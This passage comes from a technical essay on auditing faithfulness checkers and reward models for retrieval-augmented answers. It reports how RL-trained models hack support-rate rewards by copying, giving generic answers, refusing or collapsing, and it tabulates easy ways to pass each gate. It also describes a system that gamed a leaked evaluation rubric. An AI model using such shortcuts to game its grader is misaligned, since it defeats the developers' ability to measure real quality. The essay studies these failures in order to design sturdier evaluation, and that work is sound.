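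The ranking also depends on the weight of $\phi$ in the reward. The GPT checker did better than the classifier both when that weight was halved (0.547 against 0.531) and when it was doubled (0.584 against 0.545). The model behind the 0.591 figure averaged 0.94 searches per question, so it was not the one that had stopped searching.

The support rates are even harder to interpret. According to the paper's list of limitations, GPT-4o-mini computed them and was also part of the reward in two of the four configurations. The classifier's model has a support rate of 54.0% in the main results but 80.1% in another table. Its row in that table repeats three figures that the main results give for the likelihood checker, so the row may be a copying mistake. If 80.1% is correct, the "moderate" checker is strong by the paper's own definition.

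A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also reached a support rate of 85.3% with the classifier, but it kept its answer format and showed no sign of the same collapse. The researchers suggest that smaller models can find fewer shortcuts, but in Roit and colleagues' experiments the smallest model was the one that collapsed. Neither support rate nor model size is a reliable warning of collapse by itself.

### Copying and refusal under a RAG reward

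*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests a support-rate reward on long RAG answers to ASQA's ambiguous questions. Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened answers from 74 words to 14.

The usual countermeasures replaced one shortcut with another. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled, and the answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. All these methods raised the reward, but two language-model judges comparing whole answers preferred none of the trained models to the original. The paper's remedy, authored-sentence credit, did better than the other methods, but only about as well as the original model.

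*MedAgent-R1* (2026) looked for the same shortcuts in a medical agent trained with an NLI reward and found little sign of them. The agent's answers named 2.3 specific medical entities per sentence, compared with 2.1 for a version that had learned only from final answers. Their word overlap with the best-supporting evidence was 0.34, compared with 0.31 after ordinary supervised training. Of 50 cases inspected, 78% combined evidence from several passages.

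That is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the version without the faithfulness reward may be the fairer comparison, and its overlap was only 0.26. Counting entities per sentence also doesn't show whether a model writes fewer sentences. Still, the result suggests an entailment reward doesn't always lead to copied or empty answers.

### What other rewards pay for

One alternative is to give the whole answer a single all-or-nothing reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gave a response 1 point if a language model found no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The model being trained answered from memory, and the documents were used only to check its answers. This applies the weak rule from the first section to a whole answer, so the invented courier would pass. Copied answers, generic answers and "I don't know" also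 get full reward.

But a bad answer that passes the check gets no more reward than a good one. The formula for the ideal outcome multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so the model should keep the starting model's ratio of good answers to copies. A reward with finer gradations amplifies every small bias in the scorer. Long answers still become less likely if they contain errors more often, and the KL penalty has to keep them from disappearing. In one test, a penalty of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved their content. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001, so the right value seems to depend on the set-up.

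With suitable settings, the binary reward worked well. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. A model trained with VeriScore as the reward, which favors a high share of supported claims, produced irrelevant facts and trivially true generalities. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with the binary reward scored 53.9.

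Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made support a small part of the reward. Their system, VERITAS, trains a search agent that gives short answers:

$$R = 1.0 \times \text{exact match} + 0.05 \times \text{evidence used} + 0.02 \times \text{answer in reasoning}$$

The second term measures whether the agent's reasoning draws on what it retrieved, and the third measures whether the final answer appears in that reasoning. A copied or generic sentence fails the exact match and can score at most 0.07. But exact match needs a short reference answer, so it doesn't work for most help-desk questions.

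Even with these small weights, adding the evidence term from the start of training gave a higher faithfulness score (0.766 against 0.697) but fewer correct answers (43.3% against 44.7%) than adding it after the first pass through the data. The 1.4-point drop is small, and 43.3% is still about level with training on exact match alone, but the drop is larger than the 0.4-point spread across three repeat runs with the delayed start.

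Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, don't use an entailment scorer at all. They measure how much less likely the answer becomes when the most important supporting document is missing:

$$R_{\text{CLR}} = \frac{E}{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{ if } E > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0 \qquad\qquad E = \log P(y \mid D) - \log P(y \mid D \setminus d^*)$$

Here $D$ is the set of documents, $d^*$ is the one whose removal hurts most, $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\tau$ is a threshold. This reward penalises generic answers. A model can guess "Whether we refund an item depends on its condition" without reading the page, so removing the page changes little. But the reward also favours copying, because a model is unlikely to guess the page's exact wording and figures.

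The reward also favors long copied passages. If every token contributes equally, doubling the length of a copied passage raises the reward by 41%. Without the division by $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens, the model soon repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Dividing by $T$ instead kept it from learning to write longer answers. Tan and colleagues left out the KL penalty because it conflicts with this reward. Their best overall version multiplies the reward by correctness, so an answer scores zero unless it contains the expected text, but a copied passage that contains that text still scores well.

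In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was both relevant and supported, so the reward depends on relevance as well as support. When the passages couldn't answer the question, the preferred answer was a refusal. The copied and generic refund answers should therefore score lower than the good one, if the reward model can recognise that they don't answer the question.

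Their tests suggest that it often can. On a benchmark of answer pairs, their largest model chose the more faithful answer 87.2% of the time, the more concise one 76.5% and the more complete one 65.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The conciseness test includes answers that merely paste text. InternLM-2, a general-purpose reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored 16.1% on that test, so using it as a reward would probably encourage padding. But these figures come from fixed pairs of answers, and a model trained against the reward could learn to exploit weaknesses that the pairs don't cover.

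For the refund question, the rewards would treat three bad answers roughly like this:

| Reward | Copied sentence about unopened items | Whole passage pasted | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rate | Full | Full | Full |
| No contradiction (Chen and colleagues) | Full | Full | Full |
| Mostly exact match (Xu and colleagues) | At most 0.07 | At most 0.07 | At most 0.07 |
| Dependence on documents (Tan and colleagues) | High | High | Low |
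| The same, multiplied by correctness | None | High | None |
| Trained on relevance and support (Coman and colleagues) | Should be low | Uncertain | Should be low |

A developer who has reference answers could fill some of the gaps by listing the statements an answer must contain. The reward would be the share of those statements that the answer entails, minus points for unsupported claims. The copied sentence and the generic answer would then earn nothing. The pasted passage would still pass, so the reward would also need a limit on length. Training could then teach the model to exploit the scorer that checks the required statements, so that scorer needs the same tests as any other.

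### Why the evaluator must be separate

Training removes the errors that the reward scorer can detect and leaves the others, so the scorer becomes a poor test of the finished model. The summaries from Roit and colleagues give a rough idea of how poor. Before training, people rejected 73% of summaries and the scorer rejected 36%, so the scorer could have caught up to half of the bad ones. After training with the weaker penalty, people still rejected 43%, but the scorer rejected only 5%. It could then catch at most an eighth of them. (People judged only 100 articles, while the scorer's figures cover the whole test set.)

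Many of the remaining errors were names, numbers, places and job titles that weren't in the article. One summary correctly described a man as an ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The scorer accepted most of these summaries, possibly because it relied on facts from its own training.

Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge existing search agents. They report using the reward model itself for later evaluations, so the gains in faithfulness may partly reflect what that model scores highly. The increase in correct answers, from 43.1% to 44.7%, doesn't have this problem. Even a separate evaluator needs to be chosen with care, because two versions of Claude may share errors, and Kohli's results suggest that a judge from another company would also share some.

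It is also useful to track answer length, copying, refusals and searches, which can be counted without a judge and quickly enough to record throughout training. In the medical agent's run with the unguarded GPT checker, the reward levelled off at about step 50, so training would have looked finished to anyone watching only the reward. Answers then began to shrink at about step 60, searches fell at about step 110, and other languages appeared at about step 140.

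## Putting the tests together into an audit

An audit runs all of these tests on one checker, or on several that a developer is choosing between. It uses questions from real traffic, with the passages that the search component returned for them. The procedure is:

1. Fix the decision rule, the threshold and the highest acceptable pass rate for each kind of bad answer.
2. For each question, write one good answer and one control answer per failure.
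3. Have people confirm the labels.
4. Score every answer with every checker.
5. Report each control's pass rate and how often the good answer outscores it.

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) provides a precedent. This benchmark tests whether models that edit scientific manuscripts carry a changed fact through to every sentence that depends on it. Before interpreting any model's score, Kruthof ran deliberately useless editors. One returned the manuscript unchanged, one returned an empty document, one added hedges, and one returned only the opening. Kruthof set a limit for each editor in advance, with possible verdicts of pass, fail and indeterminate. The metric passed these checks, except that the verdict on the truncating editor was indeterminate on one of three corpora.

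### Fixing the rule

The developer should write down how the checker treats neutral claims, how it combines claim scores, and what score an answer needs to pass. The developer should set the passing score using a separate set of questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that evaluation tools rarely keep the data used to adjust a judge separate from the data used to validate it.

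Scoring answers with no retrieved passages shows which rule a metric applies. Nearly every factual claim should fail the strict rule, but almost everything passes the weak rule because an empty context can't contradict anything. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written without passages scored 0.978 on DeepEval's faithfulness metric, while answers written with them scored between 0.893 and 0.902.

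### Writing and labelling the answers

This version of the refund passage is long enough to illustrate all six failures: "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days. Opened items can be exchanged but are not refunded. To exchange an item, request a return code, then post the item. The exchange is free if the item arrived faulty."

| Answer | Text | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|---|
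| Good | "No. We don't refund opened items, but you can exchange yours. Request a return code, then post the item. The exchange is free if it arrived faulty." | Yes |
| Copied | "Items returned unopened are refunded within 14 days." | Yes |
| Generic | "Whether we refund an item depends on its condition." | Yes |
| Padded | "We refund opened items. You can also exchange yours. The shop has rules about returns. Some items qualify for a refund. Some items can be exchanged." | No |
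| Phrase added | "We refund opened items. This answer is consistent with the returns policy." | No |
| Reordered | "No, but you can exchange yours. Post the item. Request a return code." | No, read as instructions |
| Condition omitted | "No, but you can exchange yours. The exchange is free." | No |

Some passages contain no steps or conditions. For those passages, the developer can leave out the controls that need them, so the rows for those controls will have smaller samples.

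Two readers, without knowing which kind of answer they are reading, should label whether the passages support the answer as a whole and whether it would help the person who asked. The copied and generic answers get a yes for support and a no for helpfulness. If the readers disagree, the developer should rewrite the answer or drop it. For 200 questions there are 1,400 answers, so at 30 seconds per answer the two readers need about 23 hours in total.

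The good answers matter as much as the controls, because a checker that rejects everything would pass an audit made only of bad answers. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of questions that the context only partly covers, Ragas scored all twenty hand-labelled responses below 1, including the five that the study's author judged free of unsupported claims. No threshold separated those five from the rest. Ragas had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

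Agreement with another judge can't replace these separate pass rates. Muller and colleagues found that the scores of two small judges, Prometheus 2 7b and a fine-tuned Llama-3 8b, correlated similarly with GPT-4's. But Prometheus met the expected score in only 53% of their tests, compared with 81% for the Llama model.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A shop tests two checkers on seven answers to each of 200 questions. Checker A splits an answer into claims and passes the answer if the support rate is at least 0.8. Checker B asks a language model for the probability that the passages support the whole answer, and passes the answer if that probability is at least 0.5. "Good answer wins" is the share of questions on which the good answer scores higher than the control, counting ties as half.

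| Answer | A passes | B passes | Good answer wins, A | Good answer wins, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 194 (97%) | 142 (71%) | | |
| Copied | 198 (99%) | 190 (95%) | 22% | 30% |
| Generic | 186 (93%) | 180 (90%) | 44% | 41% |
| Padded | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) | 93% | 92% |
| Phrase added | 50 (25%) | 24 (12%) | 90% | 95% |
| Reordered | 192 (96%) | 120 (60%) | 51% | 58% |
| Condition omitted | 62 (31%) | 104 (52%) | 85% | 66% |

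The last four rows are the unsupported answers. A accepts 97% of the good answers and rejects 42% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 69.5%. B accepts 71% and rejects 64%, for a balanced accuracy of 67.5%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, but it passes 464 of the 800 unsupported answers, while B passes 288.

Whether B is the better choice depends on how common unsupported answers are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 live answers are unsupported and both checkers make errors at the same rates as in the audit. A would pass 58 unsupported answers and withhold 27 supported ones. B would pass 36 unsupported answers and withhold 261 supported ones. A company that hands withheld answers to staff may not be able to afford the staff B would require.

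The last two columns help show what to fix. A passes 80% of the padded answers, but the good answer nearly always scores higher, so a higher pass mark would fail most of the padded answers, though it would also fail more good ones. (Four supported claims out of five give exactly 0.8.) On the reordered answers, the good answer scores higher only 51% of the time, so no pass mark can separate the two, and A also needs a check that evaluates the whole answer.

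Both checkers also pass nearly all the copied and generic answers, as even a perfect scorer would.

### Confidence intervals for the audit

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, when a test set is small. It found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also do poorly. A Wilson interval is a better choice for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ questions:

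$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval for A's pass rate on the padded answers is 74% to 85%. Wilson's method differs most from the usual one when the pass rate is near 0 or 100%. If a control never passes in 30 attempts, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, while Wilson's gives 0 to 11%.

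Two checkers that score the same answers need an interval on their difference. Suppose that with the condition omitted, B alone passes 64 answers and A alone passes 22. With $b = 64$ and $c = 22$, a standard small-sample adjustment gives

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n+2} \qquad\qquad d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left(\frac{b+c+2}{n+2}-d^2\right)}$$

B's pass rate on these answers is 21 percentage points higher than A's, with an interval from 12 to 29, so B's weakness here is very unlikely to be due to chance. A's two-point lead in balanced accuracy could easily be due to chance. The four unsupported answers to each question share a passage, so an interval for the combined pass rate should treat them as one unit.

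### How FACTS Grounding rejects evasive answers

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark has a separate check for answers that ignore the request. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Language-model judges decide whether each response is *eligible*, meaning it sufficiently addresses the request, and whether the document supports all of the response. An ineligible response counts as inaccurate even if every claim is grounded.

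In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response, that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is generic in the same way as the refund answer.

These are some of the scores before and after disqualification, averaged over three judges and both halves of the benchmark:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 |
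| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 |

The first two models swapped places, although the gaps between them were within the margin of error. Jacovi and colleagues reported a reduction of 1% to 5%.

The step probably missed most evasive responses. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 labelled responses, and the reported error rates are consistent with so few disqualifications only if "positive" means ineligible. On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. A response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, so together they could catch at most 19% of the ineligible ones. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to remove only the worst responses. Letting any single judge disqualify a response would have caught at least 37% of the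 ineligible responses, but also rejected at least 16% of the eligible ones.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which keeps the same requests and eligibility step but replaces the three older judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 for both checks. The grounding prompt has also changed slightly. Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses, and the counts below follow from their published precision and recall.

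| Grounding judge | Accuracy | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 80.9% | 58 of 68 | 3 of 252 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 75.9% | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 71.6% | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

This is a real case of the problem in the invented audit. The old judge has the highest accuracy because most responses are grounded and it passes almost everything. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing judges by macro-F1, which gives the two classes equal weight.

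The new judges still miss a third to a half of the ungrounded responses. They are also among the fifteen models listed, where they rank second and third on grounding. Jacovi and colleagues found that the earlier judges scored their own outputs about 3% higher on average, so a developer shouldn't give much weight to small score differences near the top.

### Why gates work better than an average

An answer should address the question, cover the required points and be specific, as well as having support. A developer could average these four measures or make each one a *gate* that the answer must pass. Here is the difference for the original two-sentence refund passage:

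| Answer | Support | Addresses question | Required points | Specific | Average | All gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Good, plus a free courier that the shop doesn't offer | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | Fail |
| "You can exchange yours." | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | Fail |
| Copied | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Fail |
| Generic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Fail |

If the scores are averaged, the courier answer's completeness offsets its invented claims, and it would pass a threshold of 0.8. The average also doesn't show why an answer scored low. The second and third answers both get 0.88, but one needs a claim removed and the other needs one added.

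FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images, counts an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none of the known ones. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essentials in 59.9%, but did both in only 44.1%. The average of the two rates, 62.3%, is a poor guide to how many answers a user could rely on. The benchmark requires an answer to cover only half the essential facts. A shop should require all of them, because when there are only two, missing one could leave the question unanswered.

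The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a RAG competition that combined coverage and relevance in a harmonic mean, which is zero if either is zero, and scored faithfulness separately. Imbalance between the two scores lowers a harmonic mean more than an arithmetic mean, but an answer with full relevance and two-thirds coverage still scores 0.8.

Requiring an answer to pass every gate rejects more good answers than averaging over the requirements would. If each of four gates accepts 95% of good answers and the errors are independent, only 81% pass all four. A developer may have to make some gates more lenient, and should report each gate's pass rate to show which ones reject the most answers. The developer can still average results over questions, because the problem comes only from averaging over requirements within one answer.

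### How a system can get past each gate

A system tuned to pass one gate will often fail another. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a penalty for copying led Llama models to write shorter answers, between 56% and 89% of the original length. For the refund question, the likely routes are:

| Gate | Easy way to pass it | What catches this |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Copy a sentence or say something generic | Required points |
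| Limit on copying | Write very little | Required points |
| Addresses the question | Give a direct but false answer | Support |
| Required points | Paste the whole passage | Length limit |
| Specific | Add precise facts about something else | Relevance to the question |
| Length limit | Leave out conditions | Required points |

The audit depends heavily on the list of required points, so that list is the most important part to keep from the system being tested. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a report-writing system that had access to the evaluator's list and prompts. The system scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on coverage, relevance, density and citation support. When the researchers compared one of its reports with one from the ordinary system, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

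A system can get some of this advantage without a leak, because language models tend to produce similar lists when asked for the key points of a topic. Dietz and colleagues found some overlap even with lists that people wrote without a model's help. The shop should therefore have staff write its list from the policy, and keep both the list and the controls away from whoever tunes the answering system. For the same reason, training needs a separate evaluator.

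### A specification for a grounded answer

A developer can turn the gates into a written standard. Each clause needs a control that should fail and an acceptable answer that should pass, so that nobody makes the clause so strict that it rejects good answers.

| A grounded answer... | Should fail | Should pass |
|---|---|---|
| makes only factual claims that follow from the passages and the question | Padded answer, phrase added | The good answer reworded |
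| gives no false impression of order, cause or identity when read as a whole | Reordered steps | The same steps in order |
| keeps every condition that would change what the reader does | "The exchange is free." | "The exchange is free if it arrived faulty." |
| answers the question, or says that the passages don't | The copied sentence about unopened items | "The policy doesn't mention gift cards", if the question is about gift cards |
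| includes every required point | "You can exchange yours." | A short answer with every point |
| is as specific as the passages allow | Generic answer | The same answer, if the policy really leaves the decision to staff |
| leaves out what the reader doesn't need | The whole page pasted in | A quotation of the one sentence that settles the matter |

Test answers should also be as long as the system's longest real ones. The LiveRAG organisers judged only the first 300 words of each response and, for faithfulness, its first ten passages. This was a reasonable way to save money, but a false claim after the 300th word would not have lowered the response's score.

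### How many answers people should read

Controls show which failures a checker misses, but not how often those failures occur in live traffic. The checker's own pass rate doesn't show this either. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the expected pass rate as

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $\theta$ is the true share of supported answers, $q_1$ is the share of those that pass, and $q_0$ is the share of unsupported answers that fail. If 90% of the shop's answers are supported, checker A would report 93% and checker B 68%, using the error rates from the invented audit.

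*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this by solving for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For checker A the denominator is 0.39, so an error in the measured pass rate becomes about 2.6 times as large in the corrected rate. If the checker is weak enough, estimating the rate from the human labels alone is better.

The values of $q_0$ and $q_1$ must come from people's labels on a random sample of live answers, because the controls are much harder than ordinary traffic. Each answering system also needs its own sample. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Using one model's error rates for both can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected estimate favoured the worse model with high confidence.

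This correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many agreement measures, the risk of a false finding from raw judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human labels to report a result, but that is a bare minimum. If readers find no bad answers among 15 that passed, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as 20%. With 100 answers the upper limit is about 4%, and with 300 it is about 1%.

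After each major change to the system, the shop could reasonably read 100 randomly chosen answers that passed and 50 that failed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends having the judge score everything and collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. For the shop, those might be questions about exceptions or answers that draw on several pages. The shop then has to weight the readers' results for each group by that group's share of traffic. People should also read the top-scoring answers whenever scores are used to pick a winner, as the LiveRAG organisers did before announcing theirs.

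### When to renew the controls

The shop should relabel the affected answers whenever a policy changes, since an answer that was good under the old policy may now be false. It should rerun the audit after any change to the scorer, prompt, splitter or threshold, and add a new kind of control when readers find a failure that none of the existing controls represents.

Controls also become less informative as developers adjust the checker to pass them. To detect this, the shop can write answers to 50 new questions every few months and score them alongside the old ones. If the checker rejects 90% of the old padded answers but only 60% of the new ones, the developers have probably fitted it to the old set, which should then become training data.
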